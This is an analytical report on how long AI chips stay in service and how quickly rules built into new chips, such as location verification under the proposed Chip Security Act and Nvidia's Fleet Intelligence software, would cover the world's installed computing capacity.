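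SiliconANGLE's analysts expected chips to spend two years on training, two on real-time inference and two on batch work. Even so, they predicted that the large cloud companies would shorten the useful life assumed in their accounts to five years, because Nvidia now releases chips so quickly. Many of the companies the analysts cover sponsor their research. The forecast has been reasonably accurate for Amazon, but the other large owners had not made the same change by September 2026.

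Cooper rejected the accusation of fraud but agreed that the accounts may understate early depreciation. US rules do not require a company to depreciate the parts of a system separately, as international rules do when a part is a significant share of the cost. For example, a $100 system might contain $70 of chips that last four years and $30 of other equipment that lasts eight. Depreciating them separately would produce an expense of $21.25 a year for the first four years. Using a single six-year life would produce $16.67 a year, which would understate early depreciation without any fraud.

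Rental prices in 2026 count against Burry's assumption for the H100. A three-year schedule would have cut the book value of an H100 bought in early 2023 to zero by early 2026, but in October completed H100 rentals still averaged $2.74 an hour, about six times the running cost in the earlier example. However, most of the equipment behind his $176 billion consists of chips that companies have bought since 2025 or have yet to buy. The H100's rents during a shortage don't show what these newer chips will earn once supply catches up with demand. If that happens around 2028, as RenewEconomy forecasts, many Blackwell chips will be only about three years old when their rents fall.

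Even if Burry is right about Blackwell's value, owners could write down the chips and keep running them.

### What outsiders can learn from the accounts

Early retirements are the most direct evidence of chip life that companies publish. Late in 2024, Amazon decided to retire some servers and networking equipment ahead of schedule. *Description of Business, Accounting Policies, and Supplemental Disclosures* puts the charge at about $920 million for that quarter, with about $600 million more expected in 2025. Amazon cited the pace of AI development, the same reason it gave for shortening book lives. The retired equipment apparently included no A100 servers, since Amazon had not retired any by February 2026. Amazon may have been retiring ordinary servers to make room for AI.

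A charge like this gives managers some reason to avoid retiring equipment early. An H100 that cost $34,000 and has a six-year book life is still worth $17,000 on the books after three years, and scrapping it then would mean recording that amount as an immediate loss. The loss involves no new cash, but managers have to explain it to investors. Amazon's decision suggests that such a charge does not deter a large, profitable company from retiring equipment early.

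An impairment, or write-down, is harder to interpret. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, explains the US test, which requires a company to write equipment down if the undiscounted cash it expects from using and eventually selling the equipment is less than the book value. To recover $17,000 over its last three years, the H100 has to earn about 65 cents an hour after running costs, which means a rent of about $1.09 an hour, ignoring idle hours, resale and the chip's share of the server. Rents could therefore fall 60 percent from October's average before the test required a write-down. Companies also usually apply the test to groups of assets, so profitable equipment can make up for unprofitable chips. The absence of write-downs is therefore very weak evidence that a six-year life is realistic.

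Companies do not publish how many chips they retire, but their accounts allow a rough estimate of retirements in dollars. When a company disposes of equipment, it subtracts the depreciation recorded on that equipment from its running total. Meta began 2026 with a total of $57.3 billion, added $5.7 billion in the first quarter and finished with $61.5 billion, so it must have removed about $1.5 billion. If all of that came from fully depreciated servers, Meta disposed of about 1.5 percent of its servers and network equipment in three months, measured by original cost. The true figure could be lower, because the total also covers buildings and other property, or higher if some of the servers still had book value left. A low rate is unsurprising because most of Meta's equipment is new. The original cost of its servers and network equipment rose from $68.4 billion to $98.0 billion during 2025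 (Meta 2026).

Both that $98.0 billion and Amazon's equivalent figure of $172.5 billion combine AI chips with other servers, cables and switches. Amazon's figure also includes fully depreciated equipment, but Amazon does not disclose how much. Some of the chips a company uses are on another company's books. At the end of March 2026, Meta had $237.7 billion of commitments it could not cancel, mostly for rented cloud capacity and for its own equipment and data centers.

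Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia, tried to reconstruct Meta's chip fleet from public data. He picked Meta because it did not rent computing power to outsiders and had said more than its rivals about how many chips it owned. He has called for Meta to publish a fleet table that investors can audit. A table that listed chips by model and installation year and recorded how many had left service would also be the best available evidence for forecasting coverage.

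Existing plans for better disclosure fall well short of that. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle do not show depreciation as a separate line on their income statements, according to a February 2026 *Wall Street Journal* column republished by Mint. A US accounting standard approved in 2024 will require companies to break their expenses into five categories, including depreciation, but most will not have to comply until 2028. Investors will then see how much depreciation each type of cost includes. The standard does not require companies to report the age or number of their chips, or how many they retired.

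### Loans and contracts that keep chips in place

Some owners are not free to replace a chip when doing so would make financial sense, because they have borrowed against it or promised it to a customer. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion in August 2023 and $7.5 billion in May 2024 against its Nvidia chips and customer contracts. With such loans, the lender can take the chips if the borrower stops paying, and the borrower normally needs the lender's permission to sell them.

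The unpaid balance, like the purchase price, should not affect the choice, but the loan makes the chips harder to remove. The owner first has to repay it early or offer the lender other security, and a heavily indebted neocloud may be unable to do either. If it goes bankrupt, the lender will want to recover its money by selling the chips or finding someone to run them, so a default may only change who operates them. Book life does not affect any of this.

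Rental contracts have a similar effect. IREN has sold capacity on five-year contracts, and some renewed H100 leases run to 2028. A provider could offer to buy the customer out and install newer chips, but that is difficult in a shortage because the customer needs replacements at once and may not find any.

Purchase guarantees can keep chips earning revenue even when demand is weak. Meta has agreed to buy up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity over five years, minus whatever the provider sells to others. Nvidia has a comparable agreement with CoreWeave. In a glut, these providers would still be paid for chips that nobody else wanted, so they would have little reason to retire them before the agreements ended.

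A contract's length is only a minimum for how long chips stay in use, however, and chips often outlast it, as the Hopper renewals of 2026 show. Similarly, Meta's lease on a data center campus in Louisiana has a first term of four years from 2029, which Meta can extend to 20, and the buildings should outlast the first term. Expiry dates are most useful for predicting when an owner will next be free to replace a large group of chips. Meta reports how much it must pay under its commitments in 2026 and 2027, but not which chips they cover or when each contract ends.

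## Calculating how fast the installed stock turns over

If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing at its 2026 rate, chips installed before a rule's start date will make up about 40 percent of computing capacity one year later and 16 percent after two years. These figures come from a formula that uses the growth rate of the installed stock and the share of older stock that owners keep running. Growth affects the result far more than retirement does during a boom, but less once growth slows.

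### The formula

After t years, the older stock's share of all installed capacity is:

older share = s(t) / g^t

Here t is the number of years since the rule's start date. Total installed capacity, after subtracting the chips that owners retire, grows by a factor of g each year. If g is 2.5, the stock at the end of a year is two and a half times as large as at the beginning. The surviving fraction, s(t), is the share of the older stock's capacity that owners still run after t years. It starts at 1 and falls toward zero.

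Suppose owners have 100 units of capacity when the rule begins. Over two years they retire 5 of those units and buy enough new chips to bring the total to 625. The older chips then provide 95/625, or 15.2 percent, of capacity.

If every new chip complies and nobody retrofits the old ones, coverage is 1 − s(t)/g^t, or 84.8 percent in this example. If only 80 percent of new capacity complies, coverage is 80 percent of that figure, or about 68 percent, and can never rise above 80 percent.

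With no retirements, s(t) stays at 1. At g = 2.5, the older share is 40 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and 6.4 percent after three. Coverage reaches 90 percent when the stock has grown tenfold, which takes ln 10 / ln g years, or about 2.5 years at this growth rate. Getting from 90 to 99 percent takes another 2.5 years. At g = 1.5, the older share is still 44 percent after two years, and 90 percent coverage takes about 5.7 years.

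If the installed stock isn't growing, coverage rises only as owners replace old chips. If every chip lasts six years and the ages are evenly spread, owners replace one-sixth of the original stock each year, and coverage reaches 90 percent after 5.4 years.

### Retirement in a growing stock

Chip ages are not evenly spread in a growing stock, because most of the capacity is recent. If every chip lasts exactly L years and the stock has grown by the same factor g for a long time, the surviving fraction up to year L is:

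s(t) = (1 − g^−(L−t)) / (1 − g^−L)

At g = 2.5 and a six-year life, owners retire only 0.6 percent of the older capacity in the first year, compared with 16.7 percent when ages are evenly spread. This is because the chips retired that year were installed when the whole stock was far smaller.

The table combines the two formulas to give the number of years until coverage reaches 90 percent.

| Yearly growth of the stock | No retirements | Nine-year life | Six-year life | Four-year life |
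|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| None | Never | 8.1 | 5.4 | 3.6 |

In the first row, changing chip life from four years to forever changes the result by less than three months, so the long dispute over how quickly AI chips wear out matters little for coverage while the stock grows this fast. In the last row, the result depends entirely on chip life.

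Epoch AI uses the same reasoning to leave retirements out of its chip sales data. It notes that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips never wore out. At g = 2.5, they would make up 84 percent.

### The size and growth of the stock

Chipmakers had sold about 31 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, a figure that combines two estimates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) implies cumulative sales of roughly 12 million by mid-2025, 16 million by the end of September and 20 million by the end of the year. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that the total grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million. Applying half a year's growth, at a rate of 2.5 times a year, to the 20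 million at the end of 2025 gives nearly the same result, 32 million.

This is about twice the "more than 15 million" in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* (January 2026). At the same rate of growth, sales would have reached about 39 million by the end of September.

Most of the uncertainty ranges in Epoch AI's sales data run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. An error of that size would not necessarily change coverage much, because the formula uses only the ratio of new capacity to old. If the true stock were 30 percent smaller than estimated in both 2025 and 2026, the older share would be the same.

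The best-known growth figure measures sales, not the installed stock. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If sales keep growing by a constant factor, the stock's growth rate gradually approaches that of sales. For example, if yearly sales are 1, 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units, the running totals are 1, 3.5, 9.75 and 25.4, so the stock grows by a factor of 3.5 in the second year, 2.8 in the third and 2.6 in the fourth.

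The real stock has followed a similar path. Quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 arrived in volume, and their growth then slowed. Luke Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that the stock had grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. It roughly tripled during 2025 and grew by a factor of 2.6 in the year to mid-2026. So 2.5 is a reasonable value of g for the next year or two if sales keep growing as they have. Coverage would reach 90 percent in 1.9 years if g were 3.3, and in 2.8 years if g were 2.3, which is Epoch AI's older estimate for Nvidia chips alone.

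Individual companies can also differ from the world average. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If a rule had begun at the end of 2023, the capacity OpenAI already had would have been at most 6 percent of its total two years later. But OpenAI rents most of its compute, and a company that rents more chips isn't necessarily using newer ones. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center that opened in 2024. The chips there were new to Anthropic, but a rule that began in 2026 and applied only to new chips would not have covered them.

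### What happens if growth slows

The forecast growth rate doesn't have to be constant. If it varies from year to year, the denominator is the product of the yearly growth factors. Growth of 2.5, then 2.0, then 1.5 times would multiply the stock by 7.5 in three years. Without retirements, the older share would then be 13 percent instead of 6.4 percent, and coverage would reach 90 percent after about 3.7 years.

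Some slowdown is plausible. You's analysis shows signs that sales growth has already slowed further since 2024, although they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI attributes the recent growth to the largest cloud companies raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year and to chips becoming about 30 percent more cost-effective a year. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output, so capital spending can't keep growing that fast for many more years without a much larger economy.

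Suppose spending stopped growing on the day a rule began, after a long period in which sales grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that moment, owners would be adding capacity at a yearly rate equal to about 92 percent of the existing stock (the natural logarithm of 2.5 is 0.916). If chips kept getting 30 percent more cost-effective each year, coverage would reach 90 percent after 4.9 years without retirements, or after 4.3 years if chips lasted six years.

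If the capacity sold each year also stopped growing, the older share without retirements would be 1/(1 + 0.916t), which is still 35 percent after two years. Reaching 90 percent coverage would take 9.8 years without retirements and 5.2 years with a six-year chip life. The six-year life would therefore bring the date forward by 4.6 years, compared with 0.6 years when the capacity sold keeps growing by 30 percent a year. Growth could stop well within the lifetime of a rule adopted now.

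### A check against Nvidia's earlier generations

Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia's installed capacity from 2020 to 2024 show how well the formula would have worked in the past. The shares below are for the last quarter of each year, and the capacity is at 16-bit precision.

| Year | Volta | Ampere | Hopper | Total capacity (FLOP/s) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 74% | 24% | 0% | 1.4 × 10^20 | |
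| 2021 | 33% | 66% | 0% | 3.3 × 10^20 | 2.4 times |
| 2022 | 12% | 87% | 0% | 8.5 × 10^20 | 2.6 times |
| 2023 | 6% | 62% | 33% | 1.4 × 10^21 | 1.7 times |
| 2024 | 2% | 21% | 77% | 3.9 × 10^21 | 2.7 times |

If a rule covering every new Nvidia chip had taken effect at the end of 2022, a forecaster who used the long-run average annual growth factor of 2.3 and ignored retirements would have predicted an older share of 43 percent after one year and 19 percent after two. With actual growth, the formula gives 60 percent and 22 percent. The two-year forecast would have been 3 points too low, but the one-year forecast would have been 17 points too low because 2023 was a slow year in this series. An average growth rate is safer for estimating when coverage will pass 80 or 90 percent than for estimating coverage in the first few quarters.

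Ampere chips' share of the total fell from 87 percent to 21 percent in those two years, even though their capacity rose from 7.4 × 10^20 to 8.2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Owners kept installing A100s after the H100 came out, and Ampere capacity did not peak until the spring of 2024. A rule on all new chips would have covered those late A100s, but a requirement that Nvidia built only into its newest design would not have.

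The check tests only the growth half of the formula, because the series relies on Epoch AI's assumed lifespan for most retirements. Epoch AI also extrapolated from known data centers that account for only about a fifth of Nvidia's sales.

Blackwell spread at a similar pace. These chips began entering data centers in early 2025, and by mid-2026 they supplied half of the peak computing capacity of all AI chips sold, including those of Nvidia's competitors, according to the iXBT article. A feature in every Blackwell chip from the start would have reached about half of the world's capacity in roughly a year and a half.

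### Share and amount

Older chips can stay in use even as their share of installed capacity falls. Volta chips went from 96 percent of Nvidia's installed capacity in early 2020 to 2 percent in late 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that they supplied more computing power at the end of that period than at the beginning.

Even a small share of today's stock can do a great deal of work. Consider 10^26 FLOP, an amount that some AI laws use as a reporting threshold. It is nearly five times the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-4, a figure given in Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*. One percent of a stock of 15 million H100-equivalents is 150,000. At 16-bit precision, each performs about 10^15 operations per second at its rated speed, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. The time needed is:

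10^26 ÷ (150,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.7 million seconds, or about 19 days.

One percent of the mid-2026 stock of 31 million H100-equivalents is 310,000, which reduces the time to about nine days. Training at 8-bit precision could reduce it further, by up to half.

The calculation assumes that the chips can work together on one training run. Chips scattered among hundreds of owners cannot easily do that, but it is not unusual for 310,000 H100-equivalents to be concentrated together. Construction Physics uses Epoch AI's data on large clusters to estimate that a typical AI data center has around 100,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 1 has about 300,000.

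If a rule on new chips had begun in mid-2026, coverage would reach 90 percent around the end of 2028 at g = 2.5. With a six-year chip life, about 30 million H100-equivalents of the older stock would still be running then, almost 18 times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Those chips would together perform 10^26 FLOP every 2.3 hours at 40 percent of their rated speed.

Whether 90 percent coverage is enough therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. A government can accept a 10 percent gap if it only wants to know where most AI computing takes place. To stop anyone from secretly training a model of a certain size, it needs to know how much older capacity remains and who has it, and it can learn little about either from the coverage percentage. Better algorithms make secret training harder to prevent, because they let the same old chips train more capable models.

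The share is a better guide to danger than the amount in one case, when the main concern is the world's most capable models and developers keep using more compute to train them as the stock grows. Each year, a fixed quantity of old chips then falls further short of the compute used to train those models.

### Errors in counting the stock

Counting chips instead of capacity makes turnover look slower than it is. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6-fold. If the whole stock grew the same way, the chips in use at the start would make up 39 percent of units after two years but only 16 percent of capacity. The two measures can diverge within months. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more Google TPUs in the third quarter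 of 2026 than in the second, while the combined computing power of those shipments doubled.

News reports sometimes confuse the number of chips with their total computing capacity. In August 2026, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues wrote in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world had about 20 million AI chips and was on pace for 200 million by the end of 2028, because the number would double every nine months. But the nine-month doubling applies to computing capacity. If the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, it would reach only about 60 million by then. The number of chips is still useful for some purposes, such as estimating how many old chips inspectors would have to find.

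A chip's capacity depends on the kind of work it does. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li used an index of how many requests from AI agents a chip can serve at once. On that index, chips sold by mid-2025 made up 22 percent of the stock's capacity a year later, compared with 38 percent when capacity is measured as 8-bit computing power. The 4.6-fold increase is not a sound estimate of long-run annual growth, because the jump from Hopper to Blackwell was unusually large. A GB300 is rated at eight times an H200, while Epoch AI expects the next step, to Rubin, to increase capacity about 2.2 times. The index also measures theoretical capacity, and in a test with the model Kimi K3, a GB300 produced about half the predicted output.

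Epoch AI probably counts some resold chips twice, but argues that the effect on its totals is small. If chips stay in their first data center for three years while the stock grows 2.3 times a year, second-hand chips can make up at most about a twelfth of the total. For coverage, the greater risk is mistaking an old chip in a new building for a new chip. Suppose a stock of 100 units does not grow, and half of it is new after three years. If owners have moved 10 of the 50 older units to new sites, an analyst who dates chips by when their site opened would report coverage of 60 percent instead of 50. Serial numbers or manufacturing dates would prevent this mistake.

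Chips are also sold before they are installed. Epoch AI's figure of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 counts chips sold. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running then, and if it takes six, about 12 million. CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed around three months to install new hardware and start earning money from it, and by late that year it had cut this to weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when it delivers chips to a server maker, well before a cloud company receives the finished machine.

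If a rule applies to chips sold after a certain date, this lag delays coverage by its full length, because the first chips owners install after that date are ones they had already bought. At g = 2.5 and a three-month lag, the rule would cover 50 percent of running chips after one year instead of 60, and 90 percent after about 2.8 years instead of 2.5.

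## Rules built into new chips

After a legislature passes a rule on new chips, chips that comply may take years to reach data centers. Officials first have to write the detailed requirements, and chipmakers have to add the required feature. Meanwhile, owners keep installing chips that lack it. A feature that needs only software or firmware could be ready about a year after the law passes, while one that needs changes to the chip itself would probably take three years or more.

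### What the features do

Researchers call these features hardware-enabled mechanisms. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses using them to confirm facts about AI training, such as how much compute a developer used and where, while protecting trade secrets. The main functions are checking a chip's location, metering its use, licensing it, and proving what it ran.

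To check a chip's location, a trusted "landmark" server at a known site sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip can be no farther away than:

distance in kilometers = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a landmark server within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,000 kilometers of that server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is more than 2,000 kilometers away. Slow networks and deliberate delays make a chip look farther away than it is, so an owner can't use them to fake a nearby location. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, judged a software-only version feasible and relatively cheap.

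A usage meter counts a chip's operations or working hours. Data-center chips already report how busy they are, but an owner who controls the surrounding computer might alter the readings. A regulator would want the chip to sign its readings and to have a counter that the owner cannot reset.

Licensing makes a chip slow down or stop when its license runs out. It is the most forceful of the four functions because a government could refuse to renew the license. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, 2024) describes a version called offline licensing.

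Proving what a chip ran is the hardest function to build in. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save snapshots of the model being trained while the developer keeps a record of the training. An inspector could then repeat small parts of the training to check that the record matched the snapshots. Existing chips support a simpler check called attestation, in which the chip measures its own firmware and signs the measurement, and a server compares it with the expected values. This shows that nobody has altered the firmware, but not what model the owner trained.

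The table shows roughly what each function needs.

| Function | Existing feature it can use | New software or firmware | Reason to change the silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A secret key inside the chip | A program that answers timed requests | Better protection for the key |
| Usage metering | Counters for performance monitoring | Signed readings | A counter the owner cannot reset |
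| Licensing | Checks that block unapproved firmware | A license check | A secure record of time or work used |
| Proof of what was run | Attestation | Signed snapshots of the model | A separate processor to monitor the chip |

Aarne, Fist and Withers argued in *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an earlier CNAS report, that leading AI chips already had many of the necessary functions. Nvidia, for example, developed its attestation for confidential computing, which protects customers' data while a chip processes it. The attestation started with Hopper chips, according to a talk at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026). Firmware may therefore be enough when owners generally cooperate. A rule meant to stop a government or a well-funded company from cheating needs stronger protection, which is harder to add after manufacture.

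The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out in a series of reports in 2025. It adds a separate processor that monitors how the AI chip is used, and a secure enclosure that protects both from tampering. The design would be public so that rival countries could inspect it. Its rules could be updated, so once most chips had the extra processor, a government could introduce a new rule without waiting for another chip design.

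### The Chip Security Act

The main US proposal, the Chip Security Act, is much more modest. It aims to detect AI chips smuggled to China and other restricted destinations. The original bill, Cotton's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Two months later, the U.S. House of Representatives' redraft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), extended the deadline to one year.

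Representative Bill Huizenga, the main House sponsor, later prepared two versions as amendments, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025) and *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). The table compares them with Cotton's bill.

| | Cotton, May 2025 | Huizenga, August 2025 | Huizenga, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first requirement | 180 days | One year | One year |
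| Ways to comply | Location verification, by unspecified means | Audits, company certifications, timed software checks or other methods | Similar |
| Deadline for studying further mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Must the study cover ways to verify what chips run? | Yes | No | No |
| Further mechanisms | Mandatory within two years of the study, if judged appropriate | Mandatory within two years of the study, if identified | Optional within two years of the study |

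If the stock grows 2.5-fold each year, extending the deadline from 180 days to a year lets the older stock grow by about another 58 percent. The extension also gives officials time to consult. Under the June 2026 text, the department would report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose a rule within 270, and issue the final rule within a year.

All three versions apply when someone exports a chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a foreign country. US export law defines a transfer within a country as a change in the item's end user or end use. An older chip in Malaysia could therefore become subject to the rule when its owner sells it to another Malaysian company, but not while it stays with the same owner for the same purpose. The June text also exempts all chips in the United States.

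That exemption limits how much of the world's computing the Act can cover. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that about 75 percent of the computing performance in its 2025 dataset was in the United States. If AI chips in general are distributed similarly, the Act could cover at most about a quarter of the world's capacity. Catching smugglers, however, depends on the share of US-designed chips abroad that the Act covers, which could approach 100 percent.

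The June text relies on techniques that are feasible when the law takes effect. It doesn't direct the department to require physical changes to chips for location verification, or any feature that may hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. An exporter might be able to comply through inspections or inventories, without any new feature. The Act's first stage therefore mainly tests software and auditing.

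*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a writer who notes having no legal experience, points out that the inspections only have to be "periodic". With advance notice, an owner could move incriminating equipment before inspectors arrived. An owner could also show inspectors fake equipment. In a smuggling case brought in March 2026, prosecutors alleged that the defendants used replica servers to deceive inspectors (Exame, *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the allegations, but they are a good reason to combine inspections with a check that only the real chip can pass.

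By early December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to passing but not yet law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it 42–0 on March 26, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), a scandal in November over Jensen Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset increased support for tighter chip controls, and congressional leaders backed adding them to the annual defense authorization bill.

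On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach the Act to the defense bill. People familiar with the talks said the Act had undergone minimal changes, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not released the bill's final text, so the deadlines could still differ from those in the June version. Both chambers still had to pass the defense bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

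Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Chip Security Act, plans a bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting. The Chip Security Act could reveal that a chip was in the wrong country, but Foster's bill might prevent it from being used there.

### Nvidia's location software

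While Congress debated the Act, Nvidia released software that performs part of the same task. The software, Fleet Intelligence, is a free monitoring service for data centers that has been generally available since May 2026. The operator installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends information about the chips to a service that Nvidia runs. Exame, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia can estimate which country a chip is in by timing the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers.

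Nvidia lists Fleet Intelligence support for Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, with attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Fleet Intelligence could run on about 95 percent of the Nvidia capacity sold by mid-2026. That capacity totaled roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and the two generations before Hopper accounted for about 900,000 at the end of 2024. The 95 percent figure assumes that owners added few of these older chips after 2024. Attestation could cover around three-quarters of Nvidia's capacity, since Blackwell made up half of the capacity of all AI chips sold, including those from other companies.

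Actual use of Fleet Intelligence was far lower. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covered more than 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia had delivered roughly 10 million AI chips by late 2025, so this was probably 1 percent or less of the total.

The low figure is unsurprising, because operators could choose whether to install the software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, argued that a voluntary tool was unlikely to do much against smuggling for the same reason. Nvidia has since begun to require it, starting in early November with new cloud partners in Southeast Asia. On November 30, three days before Huang testified in public to a Senate committee, Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds outside the United States. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio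 per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or exactly how it would check location during audits.

Nvidia is well placed to enforce this, because neoclouds depend on it for their next chips. It has much less influence over owners who buy used chips and don't need its support.

### From enactment to installed chips

Jeff Dean of Google wrote in 2019 that designing a machine-learning chip took about 18 to 24 months. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the company had sent the finished designs of its Rubin chips to TSMC. The first production shipments came in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Manufacturing and testing therefore took about a year or slightly more, and the design work had begun well before that.

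A law passed in December 2026 would be much too late to change Rubin's silicon. It might also be too late for Feynman, the generation planned for 2028. If Feynman follows a schedule similar to Rubin's, Nvidia will finish the design during 2027, before the Commerce Department has to issue its final rule. Nvidia releases a new generation every year, but it develops several at once, so adding a new feature takes more than a year.

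The table shows two cases for a law enacted at the end of 2026. Both assume that the final rule takes a year, that owners install chips three months after sale, and that the stock grows 2.5-fold each year. For simplicity, both also assume that the rule covers all new AI chips worldwide, unlike the Chip Security Act. The second case allows two years from the final rule to the first production chips, then six months for chipmakers to stop selling older designs.

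| Step | Firmware feature | New-silicon feature |
|---|---|---|
| Law enacted | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| Final rule | December 2027 | December 2027 |
| First production chips with the feature | December 2027 | December 2029 |
| All new chips sold have it | December 2027 | June 2030 |
| Owners begin installing only compliant chips | March 2028 | September 2030 |
| 50 percent coverage | End of 2028 | Mid-2031 |
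| 90 percent coverage | October 2030 | April 2033 |

The firmware feature reaches 90 percent coverage in less than four years and the new-silicon feature in a little over six. Turnover accounts for most of the time in the firmware case, but for new silicon the steps before full compliance take longer than turnover. The 180-day deadline in Cotton's bill would have brought the firmware date forward by about six months, to spring 2030, if chipmakers could have prepared the firmware in time.

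A chipmaker might save time by starting design work before the final rule. Under the June text, the department has to name its preferred mechanisms within 210 days, about five months before the final rule is due. Designers could start then, but they could lose much of their work if the department later changed its choice, so many companies would probably wait.

The delay also leaves far more chips without the feature. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a two-year delay makes the stock of older chips about six times as large (2.5²). From the mid-2026 total of 31 million H100-equivalents, it would grow to about 120 million by the end of 2027 and 770 million by the end of 2029. Once all new chips comply, the *share* of older chips falls at the same rate in either case, so a coverage percentage doesn't show this difference.

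Growth may well slow before 2030, which would leave fewer older chips in use, but their share would fall more slowly. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year in September 2030, just as all newly installed chips began to comply, and chips lasted six years, a new-silicon feature would reach 90 percent coverage around mid-2035, more than eight years after enactment. A new-silicon rule would therefore reach high coverage quickly only if rapid growth continued well into the 2030s.

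The Act's later mechanisms could follow a similar schedule. If it becomes law in December 2026, the first study of further mechanisms is due by December 2028, and the department could wait until December 2030 to require any of them. Those two years are about enough to design a new chip. At 2.5-fold growth, the mechanisms would then cover 90 percent of chips abroad in late 2033. But the June text makes this second requirement optional, so a forecast should not assume it.

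### Chips that owners already have

A retrofit could shorten the timeline more than a faster design process could. Suppose a location check works on 95 percent of the older stock and owners install it on four-fifths of those chips by the rule's start date. Coverage then begins at 76 percent instead of zero. If all new chips comply, the time to reach 90 percent is:

ln(10 × 0.24) ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.96 years

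The 0.24 is the share of capacity not covered at the start. The retrofit cuts the wait for 90 percent coverage from 2.5 years to less than one. If owners installed the check on only half of the compatible chips, reaching 90 percent would still take about 1.8 years. IAPS thought location features could help verify where chips are after they are sold. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a later IAPS guide by Avellar, sets out verification methods that could be in place in about a year.

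The main difficulty is finding the owners and getting them to cooperate. An honest company can add the check during ordinary maintenance, but a smuggler won't, and a missing reply is a useful warning only if somebody knows that the chip exists and where it should be. That would require a registry of older chips. In September 2026, *Tracking AI Chips*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommended that a single organization be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after several sales. The June text would allow the Commerce Department to keep such a record and to verify the location of chips already exported. Depending on how the department interpreted this power, it could cover chips exported before the rule.

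A software update cannot add a tamper-resistant enclosure or a counter built into the silicon. Technicians might be able to fit existing servers with an outer enclosure and monitoring equipment for FlexHEG, but they would have to open and refit machines in thousands of data centers, and inspectors would have to check the work. Retrofitting could make sense for a few very large clusters under an international agreement, but probably not for all the chips already in use.

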